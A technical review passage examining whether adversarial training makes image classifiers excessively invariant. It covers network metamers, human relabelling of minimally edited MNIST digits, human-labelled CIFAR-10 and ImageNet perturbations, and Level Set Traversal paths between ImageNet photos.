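A network's degree of robustness was a poor predictor of how well people recognised its metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognition of final-stage metamers had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099), though a sample this small can't rule out a modest relationship. In a more direct comparison, two modified AlexNets were about equally robust, but one had substantially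 more recognisable metamers. That network filters out fine detail before lowering the resolution, whereas the other begins with fixed filters that imitate the brain's first visual area.

A network can in principle be robust and still fail the metamer test. Robustness requires the network to give an image the same label as the original if people can't tell the two apart. The metamer test requires people to see the right kind of object in images that the network doesn't distinguish from the original. A classifier that gives every image the same label meets the robustness requirement but fails the metamer test, because every image is then a metamer of every other.

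Adversarial training directly rewards only the first property. One plausible reason it still helps is that the activations of a standard network respond strongly to faint patterns. A search that starts from noise can match the activations of a dog image by adding these patterns, without producing anything that looks like a dog. The same patterns have little effect on a robust network, so the search has to make large, visible changes. This fits the long distances that Engstrom and colleagues measured, although neither experiment isolates the cause.

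Feather and colleagues also tested one network's metamers on other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from its robust versions. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Many of a standard network's invariances therefore seem to be specific to that network and unnecessary for telling objects apart. Adversarial training removes some of these invariances. If it had only replaced them with new ones specific to the robust network, other networks would have done no better with that network's metamers.

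That account predicts that an image matched to several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because it can't match them all by exploiting the quirks of one. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tries this with groups of networks and extends the analysis to a vision transformer. With a suitable search, late-layer metamers of groups of convolutional networks, robust or standard, can look natural and recognisable. However, such an image is weak evidence about any single network in the group, because that network may also represent many unrecognisable images like the original, even though the others don't.

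### Looking for the worst metamer

All these searches stop at the first image that matches, which may not be typical of the images that match. A ResNet-50's penultimate layer has 2,048 values, far fewer than its input, so even a robust network must represent many different images almost identically. The searches from noise usually reach an image that resembles the target, but other matching images may not resemble it.

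Nanda and colleagues went looking for the exceptions. They added a term to the search:

$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2} + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(x)$$

Here g(x) is the representation of the image under construction, x_t is the target and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The ordinary search omits this term. Setting it to −LPIPS(x, x_t) steers the search toward images that look unlike the target. LPIPS measures how different two images look. It is computed from the early layers of an ImageNet network and adjusted to fit human similarity judgments.

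The share of reconstructions that resembled the target more than the starting noise, as scored by LPIPS, fell sharply:

| Robust network | Ordinary search | Search for dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-18 | 42.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet VGG16 | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 63.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121 | 82.8% | 1.3% |

On this evidence, robust networks still represent some very different images alike, and adversarial training has mainly made such images harder to find from a random start. Nanda and colleagues prefer the ordinary search for comparing networks, because almost every network scores close to zero under the search for dissimilar images.

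The exact percentages are less reliable than the people's answers, because no one surveyed people about these images. LPIPS also scored the ordinary reconstructions of the ImageNet ResNet-50 at about half the rate that people did. The same metric guided the search and scored its results, and because LPIPS is built from neural networks, the search may sometimes have changed the score with a faint pattern instead of finding an image that people would call different. At least some of the failures are real, since the printed examples include robust reconstructions that look nothing like their targets. A later method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, applies the same idea to a single output unit.

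The extra term can also make the match less accurate. Feather and colleagues noticed that images generated with their smoothness term tended to match the activations less closely, even when they met the criteria. Even a slightly worse match makes a dissimilar image weaker evidence of invariance, because later layers can magnify small differences.

### Passing without knowing what a dog is

The metamer test measures whether people can name images that a network represents the same way as a natural image. Failing the test shows that the network has discarded something people need for recognition. Passing shows less, because a model can pass without being able to recognise anything. Feather and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its input unchanged, which passes perfectly because its only metamer of a photo is the photo itself. A program that shrank photos to thumbnails would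 also pass, as long as people could recognise the thumbnails.

Engstrom and colleagues found that robust networks' representations are approximately invertible, meaning that a search can recover much of the original image from them. So some of the networks' success may come from keeping more of the image rather than from sorting images as people do.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) offer some support for this in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. They replaced the final linear classifier of a trained network and trained only the new classifier on a different task. Adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones when the new task was different enough from the original, and their advantage grew with the difference. The robust representation had evidently kept details that the original task didn't need.

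Keeping a detail is different from using it, and Terzi and colleagues argue that a robust classifier uses *less* information about its input. Their argument starts from how strongly the representation z of an image x responds to a small perturbation of size ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1$$

KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. λ₁ is the strength of the representation's response in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training reduces the left side and therefore λ₁. Since λ₁ is the strongest response, reducing it limits the response in every direction.

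An ordinary network has no randomness in z, so the distributions in the formula need a source of noise. Terzi and colleagues add noise to the network's parameters, about as much as they can without greatly raising the loss. They call the information about the image that survives this noise "effective information". Adversarial training lowers the effective information because it weakens the network's response to the image, and a weak response is easily lost in the noise. Without the noise, a long search can still reconstruct the image from the weak response.

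A recognisable reconstruction can therefore contain details that hardly affect the classifier's decision. The classifier may also use features that only happen to correlate with a class in the dataset. Terzi and colleagues found that the colour green was closely tied to the class "frog" in the CIFAR-10 networks. If a metamer of a frog photo kept the green, it would look right to people, but it wouldn't show whether the network had relied on the frog or on its colour.

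The test is also looser than the usual standard for metamers in human vision, which is that people can't tell them apart. Participants here only had to name the right category. Feather and colleagues chose this test because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to recognising an object. The stricter standard may be achievable in peripheral vision, which is coarse. *MAME* (2025), which uses people's feedback to search for images they can't tell apart, cites evidence that metamers from adversarially trained networks account better for human peripheral vision.

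Finally, a search that starts from noise isn't designed to find the small edit that turns one object into another. A robust network could yield recognisable metamers for every 3 in a test set and still classify one of those 3s as a 3 after someone redraws it as a 5. Recognisable metamers are therefore compatible with the invariant decisions that attacks on digits have found.

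## Altered digits that people relabel and robust models do not

Tramèr and colleagues looked for small class-changing edits, which a search from noise isn't designed to find. They turned handwritten digits into other digits while staying within the radius that robust models withstand, asked people to label the results, and checked whether the models gave the new labels. Robust models gave them less often than an undefended model did. The experiment measures only final decisions, and it is the most direct evidence that robust training makes those decisions excessively invariant. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which has the same five authors, contains an earlier version of the experiment.

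### The smallest edit that changes the class

The experiment tests an argument about distances. For an image x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

O is the oracle and ⊥ is the garbage class, so ε*(x) is the size of the smallest edit that turns x into a recognisable member of another class. In the paper's opening example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, so ε* for that 3 is at most 20 in the ℓ0 norm.

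Moving the whole 3 a few pixels sideways leaves it a 3 but usually changes more than 20 pixels, so this edit is usually larger in the ℓ0 norm than the one that changes the class. A distance is *aligned* with the oracle if every image of x's own class is closer to x than any image of another class.

Suppose that 20 pixels is the smallest class-changing edit for this 3, and that the shifted 3 differs from it by 60 pixels.

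- With a radius of 15, a robust network answers "3" for every image within 15 pixels. Its robustness guarantees nothing about the shifted 3, which it may misclassify. That would be a sensitivity failure.
- With a radius of 30, the 5 is inside the radius. A network that is robust around this 3 gives the 5 the same label, which is an invariance failure.

If the radius is below ε*, a sensitivity failure is possible, but the network might still classify the shifted 3 correctly. Once the radius reaches ε*, an invariance failure is certain for any network that is actually robust around x. A radius of 60 would cover the shifted 3, but it would also make an invariance failure certain for such a network.

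A classifier can get both images right, as people do. Adversarial training can't achieve this by adjusting the radius, because it treats all perturbations of a given size alike. It also uses one radius for every image, although ε* varies. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs, which makes it hard to choose a single suitable radius.

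Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned distance, under which every image is closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class, is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could keep a single example of each class and correctly label any new image by finding the closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels. The proof covers only perfect alignment, so an imperfect distance that matches human judgment better than the usual norms could still reduce the number of images for which no radius works.

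The mismatch also exists in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photo and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another. These edits had ℓ2 norms of 19 and 22, and random noise of the same size is invisible. Such edits are possible in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels. But the robust ImageNet networks that Engstrom and colleagues studied had a robustness radius of only 3, so their robustness doesn't require them to ignore the pineapple.

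### Editing digits without consulting a model

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which existing models could withstand large perturbations. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 0.4, which is enough to draw new medium-grey strokes on the black background and to fade old strokes from 1 to 0.6.

A toy classifier from Jacobsen and colleagues shows how a model can withstand such changes and ignore the new digit. It rounds every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before passing the image to a network. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding hardly affects accuracy, and it undoes most perturbations smaller than 0.5. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes with a brightness of 0.4, rounding erases those strokes too, and the network gives the same answer as before.

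The main experiment used automated edits for both the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ0 method works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all training digits with a different label.
2. Rotate the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. None of this should change their labels. Pick the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
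3. Find the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to pick the result that looks most like a real digit of its class.

In the printed example, the closest digit is a 3. It differs from the 8 in three clusters of pixels, but only one of them matters for the class. Leaving out unnecessary changes, such as the other two clusters, roughly halved the size of the edits. Successful edits changed an average of 25.9 of the image's 784 pixels.

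The ℓ∞ method is simpler. It picks a target digit from a class that tends to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target by at most the radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

No step uses the classifiers under test, so every model is tested on the same edits. This saves on human labels, which are expensive. It also means that low scores can't come from a search for one model's weaknesses. An attack designed for a single model might find more failures.

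### What people and models called the results

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unedited. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unedited images, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless answers can't account for many of the new labels. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates, where success means that people switched to a different digit:

| Edit | Automated | Hand-made |
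|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a radius of 0.4, the hand-made edits succeeded more than twice as often as the automated ones, so the automated method misses many class changes that are possible within that radius. For at least 88% of the hand-edited digits, ε* is 0.4 or less. Even a radius of 0.3, the usual choice for MNIST, is large enough to change the class of about a quarter of them.

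By the stated threshold, an edit succeeds if 70% of the panel agree on a new label, but the counts don't quite fit this. The text lists 55 of 100 ℓ0 edits with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107. The text of the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues lists 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, although its table also lists 55%. For ℓ∞ edits at 0.3, that paper's text lists 14 successes and its table lists 21%. Both papers use the most frequent human label when they test models, so 55 and 21 are probably the counts under that looser rule. If so, the success rates at the 70% threshold are 48% and 14%.

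Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the automated edits that had changed people's answers:

- an undefended ResNet-18
- a classifier that uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist ℓ0 perturbations
- ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", which compares how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce the image
- Binary-ABS, a version of ABS that first rounds the pixels to black or white
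- two adversarially trained networks, one with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and one with an ℓ2 radius of 2

All six models classified 99% of unedited digits correctly. The table shows human agreement, the share of edited digits for which a model chose the new label that people gave them. An asterisk marks edits of a kind or size that the model was not designed to withstand.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
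|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

On the ℓ0 edits, the three models designed to withstand ℓ0 perturbations gave the new label 38% to 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the undefended network. The undefended network's sensitivity to small perturbations can't explain its 80%, because arbitrary changes would rarely match the digit people chose.

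The usual robustness score does not show these failures because it is measured against the original labels. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, but it gave the new label for only 8% of the edits of that size that people relabelled.

Most models did worse on the smaller ℓ∞ edits than on the larger ones. All of these edits changed the digit that people saw, and a smaller edit is less likely to change the model's answer, so it is the stronger attack.

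### A certified model

Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a certified MNIST network. For at least 87% of the test digits, it provably gives the original digit's label to every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. If people see a different digit in one of those images, the network is certain to be wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the network on all 100 automated edits at 0.4, including those that hadn't changed people's answers. The network gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 hand-made edits, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

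A model that always gave the original label would score about the same. People relabelled 37 of the 100 automated edits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so this model would agree with them on 63% of the automated edits and 12% of the hand-made ones. The drop from 63% to 12% therefore reflects how much more often the hand-made edits changed people's labels, not a different kind of mistake by the network.

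The proof remains valid because it concerns only whether the network's answer changes within a fixed radius of each test digit. Anyone who can alter a test digit within that radius so that people see a different digit can therefore find a failure without running the network.

### Small samples and a baseline that moved

The comparison with undefended models is the weakest part of the evidence, because the scores at ℓ∞ 0.3 rest on only 21 edited digits. The undefended network got 7 right (33%), ABS got 3 (14%), and the ℓ∞-trained network got none. The undefended network's lead over ABS could easily be chance, though its lead over the ℓ∞-trained network is unlikely to be. Because the undefended network still missed 14 of the 21 digits, robust training at this radius seems to worsen a failure that is already common without it.

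The baseline also changed between the two papers. In the 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended model gave the human label for 54% of the ℓ0 edits and none of the ℓ∞ edits at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues report 80% and 33% for their undefended model. The ℓ0 scores of the five robust models are identical in both papers, and two of them, ABS (58%) and the ℓ∞-trained network (56%), are slightly better than the 2019 baseline. Whether every robust model does worse on ℓ0 edits therefore depends on the choice of undefended model.

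Among the robust models, greater robustness did not always mean less agreement with people's new labels. Binary-ABS was the most robust to ℓ0 perturbations of 25 pixels, with 63% accuracy against the original labels, compared with 45% for the sparse Fourier classifier and 40% for the ℓ2-trained network. It also matched people's new labels more often than either of them. These models differ in design as well as robustness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of robust training.

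Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of one architecture at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks matched people's labels on the ℓ∞ edits less often. The same happened on the ℓ0 edits with networks trained against ℓ1 perturbations, whose size is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. This is better evidence than the six-model table because the networks differ only in training radius.

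*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* provides a partial replication with a new network, a small one trained on MNIST and then retrained adversarially at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Retraining lowered the network's agreement with human labels from 80.0% to 57.9% on 100 hand-made edits published by Tramèr and colleagues. Accuracy on unedited digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain most of the drop. Because the experiment reused existing edits, it doesn't test whether other edits would give the same result. The paper also found the attack's automatic labels unreliable and used labels from ten people instead.

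Human agreement is also limited as a measure because it counts any wrong answer as disagreement, not just the original label. The 2019 paper says the models' wrong answers were the original labels, whereas the 2020 paper says only that they differed from the new labels.

On other kinds of images, an adversarially trained network can agree with people more than networks without that training do. *Controversial stimuli (2019)* tested MNIST models on images designed to make different models disagree, and measured the correlation between each model's judgments and people's. Across these images and ordinary digits, the correlation was 0.62 for a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 2, and between 0.52 and 0.59 for four networks without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues' network, trained the same way at the same radius, had the lowest score of all on ℓ0 edits, at 27%. The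 harm they found therefore concerns small class-changing edits, and does not necessarily mean that robust networks match people's judgments of unusual images less well in general.

### Large radii, and failures outside them

A more basic objection is that the experiment uses much larger radii than are common for natural images. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 (about 0.03). If no class-changing edit fits within the smaller radius, the misalignment argument doesn't imply any invariance failure.

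Tramèr and colleagues reply that the conflict isn't visible on complex images yet because nobody can train models that withstand large perturbations of them. They also cite work on perturbations closer to the size at which the conflict would appear. Some defences for CIFAR-10 aim for a radius of 32/255, although Sharif and colleagues had found that perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on that dataset. On ImageNet, a pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is one of the dataset's classes.

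They also reply with evidence that invariance rose even at small radii. Networks trained on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 or less already did worse than an undefended network on the class-changing edits. The network trained at 0.2 had hardly any robustness beyond that radius, with only 6% robust accuracy against perturbations of 0.3, compared with 92% for a network trained at 0.3. Yet it was more likely than the undefended network to miss class changes of 0.3 and 0.4.

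The misalignment argument can't explain this result, because it applies only to edits *within* the training radius. Training at a small radius must also have changed how the network responds to larger edits. One possible cause is that the network relies on overly-robust features, patterns that predict the label in MNIST but remain after edits large enough to change it. Choosing a radius below ε* avoids the failures that the argument shows are inevitable, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's prediction will change when a larger edit changes the class.

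### Why this fits with the results on hidden layers

Adversarial training seemed to *reduce* excessive invariance when Engstrom and colleagues matched images' activations at a hidden layer. Tramèr and colleagues reply that that result concerns internal activations when the image can change without limit, whereas their own result concerns the model's final answer under bounded edits.

A robust network can pass the matching test and fail the relabelling test on the same digit. Suppose it gives an image of a 3 logits of 9 for "3" and 1 for "5", and someone edits the image into a 5. If the logits change to 5 for "3" and 4 for "5", the network has responded strongly to the edit but still answers "3", so it fails the relabelling test. It would pass the matching test because a search for an image with the original logits would not settle on the edited image, whose logits are too different.

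The searches also run in opposite directions. Engstrom and colleagues fixed the activations and examined the resulting image, while Tramèr and colleagues limited the edit and examined the resulting answer. Robust networks respond weakly to small edits, which makes accidental matches harder to find but can also keep the network from switching to the new label after a small but important edit.

The radii differ too. The ImageNet networks' radius was far too small to cover the goldfinch edit, but people could redraw many of the digits within the digit networks' radii. Neither experiment measures how far redrawing a digit moves a robust network's hidden activations, and that measurement would test the explanation directly.

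### Class changes in natural images

Later studies asked people to label perturbed photographs and showed that small edits can change the class of these images too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Under attack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled those perturbed images, as did GPT-4, an AI model that accepts both text and images.

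An image counted as valid if two of these four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same new label. The rest were too ambiguous to show a clear object.

For roughly 280 images, the network switched to the same new label that people chose. The benchmark counted these changes as errors, but they are not invariance failures. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%. The result suggests that ε* is at most 8/255 for some natural images, so the norm and human judgment already conflict at the usual radius. The exact share of such images is uncertain because only three people labelled them, all from the research team.

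AutoAttack can't show how often the network's prediction stays the same after such changes, because it searches for perturbations that change the prediction. It found none on the other 7,371 images. If some of those images also have a class-changing edit within the radius, the network's prediction probably doesn't change in response, but the raters looked only at images on which the attack had succeeded.

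Adversarial training may teach models this mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photo of a horse that, after the weaker attack used in training, looks like either a dog or a horse. Its training label would still be "horse". This single example shows that the problem can occur during training, but not how often.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan, 2022) addresses this problem on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255. Some perturbations within the larger radius change the label people would give and others don't, so a single training rule doesn't suit all of them. The method tries to align the network's predictions with the labels people would give, and the paper reports better robustness than existing defences at both radii.

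On larger photographs, robust networks appear to be more sensitive than people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 radius of 3 to design perturbations of ImageNet photos. They showed each altered photo for 200 milliseconds to online participants, 119 in total, who chose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations of size 30 changed about 90% of people's answers. When a perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

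For scale, two ImageNet photos typically differ by about 130 in the same norm. Blending a photo with one of the target animal, much as the ℓ∞ method did with digits, had no effect on how people classified it at sizes up to 30. Perturbations designed with a standard network had almost no effect either. Finding small perturbations that change the class people see in a photo therefore seems to require a robust network as a guide. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested this approach for moving beyond MNIST.

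Using a robust network to choose the perturbations also biases the comparison. Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did before their answers changed equally often. But this method selects perturbations that affect robust networks, so it would have missed any change that people notice and robust networks ignore. The factor of two therefore shows that these networks are still too sensitive in some directions, but not whether they are too invariant in others.

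## Following paths of constant confidence between ImageNet images

Photographs are harder to redraw than digits because two photos of different classes rarely differ in only a few pixels. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) instead used the network to turn one photo, such as a goose, into another, such as a Scottish terrier, choosing each step so that the network's confidence in "goose" hardly fell. This confidence, the softmax probability of the first photo's class, is the only property of the network that they measured, both along the path and in the region around it.

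The results for robust networks conflict. With robust training, the path stops farther from the terrier, which suggests less invariance. But a robust ResNet-50's confidence also stays high over more of the space between the photos, which suggests more invariance.

### How the path keeps its level

A level set is the set of all images to which a network gives one class the same probability, much as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. The gradient of the loss crosses a level set at right angles, just as the steepest way up a hill crosses the contour lines. An ordinary attack moves along the gradient to change the confidence as fast as possible, while a small change at right angles to the gradient leaves the confidence almost the same. Each image has 150,528 values, so wherever the gradient isn't zero, there are 150,527 independent directions at right angles to it.

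Level Set Traversal uses this freedom to move from a source image towards a target image x_t. From the current image x, it does the following:

1. Compute the vector to the target, Δx = x_t − x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the source's class with respect to the pixels.
3. Remove the part of Δx that lies along g:

$$v = \Delta x - \frac{g\cdot\Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

4. Move x by a small fraction of v, which was 1% in the main ImageNet experiments.
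5. Add a small correction in the direction of −g, which lowers the loss and so raises the confidence. It changes each pixel by at most 0.002.
6. If the confidence is now more than 0.2 below the source's, stop and keep the previous image. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

The correction helps because level sets curve, so a straight step at right angles to the gradient drifts off them.

A two-pixel image can illustrate one step. Suppose the source is (0.4, 0.2), the target is (0.4, 0.7), and the loss is the sum of the squared pixel values, so its level sets are circles around (0, 0). The source's loss is 0.20. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the confidence, so the source's confidence is e^(−0.20), or about 0.82. The gradient at the source is twice its pixel values, (0.8, 0.4).

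- The vector to the target is (0, 0.5).
- Its dot product with the gradient is 0.2, and ‖g‖² is 0.8, so the part along the gradient is 0.25 × (0.8, 0.4) = (0.2, 0.1). Removing it leaves v = (−0.2, 0.4).
- Moving by half of v, a much larger fraction than 1%, gives (0.3, 0.4). The confidence drops to 0.78.
- A correction of −0.05g = (−0.04, −0.02) gives (0.26, 0.38) and brings the confidence back to 0.81.

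The distance to the target has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35, and the confidence has dropped by 0.01. Moving halfway to the target in a straight line would have led to (0.4, 0.45), where the confidence is 0.70. With only two pixels, the path can't get much closer to the target, because the circle doesn't pass near it. An ImageNet photo has far more pixels, so the path has many more directions in which it can move while keeping the confidence nearly constant.

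### How close the paths get

Balasubramanian and colleagues used about 1,000 ImageNet photos as sources and paired each with five random targets from other classes. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The adversarial training used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, or about 0.016.

The next table compares the end of each path with its target. RMSE is the root-mean-square difference in pixel values, and SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS is the learned measure of visual difference that Nanda and colleagues used.

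| Network | RMSE | ℓ∞ | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

On all four measures, paths end closer to the target for the standard networks than for the robust ones. The printed end points for the robust ResNet-50 still look very much like their targets, though one meerkat contains traces of the terrier it started from. End points for the robust DeiT-S show clearer traces of their starting images. No panel of people labelled any of these images, so the claim that people would see the target's class rests on the four measures and the printed examples.

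The standard ResNet-50's score depends mostly on how many steps the search ran. If step 3 removed nothing, each step would shorten the distance to the target by 1%, and 100 steps would multiply it by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In a separate test on 500 images, the RMSE after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps was 0.141, 0.052, 0.019 and 0.008, and the first two drops match that factor. The path therefore heads almost straight for the target, and keeping the confidence up barely slows its approach.

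Paths do end farther from the target image on the robust networks, but the comparison probably overstates the difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that robust networks need more steps to get equally close, yet they gave every network at most 400. A longer search might have brought the robust ResNet-50's end points nearer, but not arbitrarily near. A network that is robust around a target photo of a terrier labels every image within 4/255 of it "terrier", so a path that must keep a different label can't get that close. That part of the distance follows from the network's robustness alone.

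### Confidence in the space between the photos

The second set of measurements covers the images between the source and the end points. Mixing two images in varying proportions gives a straight line between them, and mixing three gives a triangle. Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged the confidence in the source's class along the lines from each source to its five end points. They also averaged it over 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle formed by the source and two end points.

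The networks differ in their average confidence on the source photos, so the last column gives the triangle average divided by that confidence.

| Network | Source | Lines | Triangles | Triangles ÷ source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

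For ResNet-50, the robust version keeps 94% of its confidence across the triangles, while the standard version keeps 57%. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training demonstrably makes insensitivity worse, but the DeiT-S results don't support that conclusion. They attribute the less clear trend for DeiT-S to the robust version's low confidence on the source photos, but the two versions are almost equal after dividing by that confidence.

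They also report the share of each triangle where the confidence is no more than a given amount below the source's:

| Network | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 13% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 49% | 79% | 85% | 88% |
| DeiT-S, standard | 54% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| DeiT-S, robust | 20% | 43% | 63% | 76% |

The robust ResNet-50 leads its standard version at every threshold. The robust DeiT-S trails its standard version at the three tighter thresholds and moves slightly ahead only at 0.3. It also has an advantage at that threshold, because a drop of 0.3 is a larger share of its 0.76 than of the standard version's 0.85.

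The triangle scores depend on the search settings as well as the network. A larger step size raised the standard ResNet-50's triangle confidence from 0.56 to 0.61, while its end points stayed about as close to their targets. The small difference between the two DeiT-S versions therefore means little.

The distance to the target matters more. Paths that stop early leave more of the source image in their end points, which makes it easier to stay confident across the triangle. After 200 steps, the standard ResNet-50 had a triangle confidence of 0.70 and an LPIPS of 0.064, close to the robust version's 0.057. In this fairer comparison, the standard network keeps 70% of its confidence instead of 57%. The robust network keeps 94%, so the difference in end points explains only part of the gap between the two networks.

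The same correction would probably make the robust DeiT-S look less invariant than the standard version. The robust version's end points are much farther from their targets, which should have raised its triangle score, yet the two versions score about the same. This assumes that DeiT-S behaves like ResNet-50 here, and nobody has reported a comparison of the two DeiT-S versions at equal distances.

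Results on CIFAR-10 agree with those for ResNet-50. Three robust WideResNets, wider variants of ResNet trained at a radius of 8/255, had average confidences of 0.63 to 0.75 on the source images and 0.79 to 0.89 in the triangles. A standard WideResNet's average confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.86. The robust networks' confidence probably rises away from the source because the correction in step 5 increases confidence even when it has not fallen. Their scores therefore reflect both the network's own invariance and the effect of the search. There is fairly good evidence that robust training extends these confident regions in convolutional networks, but none for the one transformer tested.

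### Are these invariance failures?

An end point that looks just like a terrier but gets the label "goose" is an invariance failure relative to the goose and an ordinary sensitivity failure relative to the terrier. For standard networks, "sensitivity failure" seems the more natural description. When Balasubramanian and colleagues turned off the correction in step 5, the standard ResNet-50's paths ended much farther from their targets, at an LPIPS of 0.147. Allowing a correction of just 0.0002 per pixel per step reduced the distance to 0.002. The network evidently still assigns the label "goose" because of a faint pattern added to the picture of the terrier, much as in a standard attack. Its confidence also collapses if the image moves even slightly past the end point along the line from the source.

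They conclude that standard attacks don't produce connected regions. They attacked photos so that a standard ResNet-50 gave them another photo's class, then followed the straight line between each attacked photo and the other photo. For 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in that class was high at both ends and nearly zero in between. On the lines found by Level Set Traversal, the median stayed near 1.

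Later work suggests that the connection is less special. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the highest loss along straight lines between ImageNet photos that GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, classifies confidently. This peak averaged 2.27 between two real photos of the same class and 5.82 between a real photo and an attacked one. They then slightly adjusted the image with the highest loss and rerouted the path through the adjusted version, repeating this where necessary. In every case they tried, this produced a path on which the loss stayed low.

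Vrabel and colleagues found such paths even in an untrained network, so the existence of a path is weak evidence that training has taught a network to ignore something. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) also reports a path between inputs of the same class in every case studied. Vrabel and colleagues regard the end points of Level Set Traversal as pathological images, unlike anything the model normally receives.

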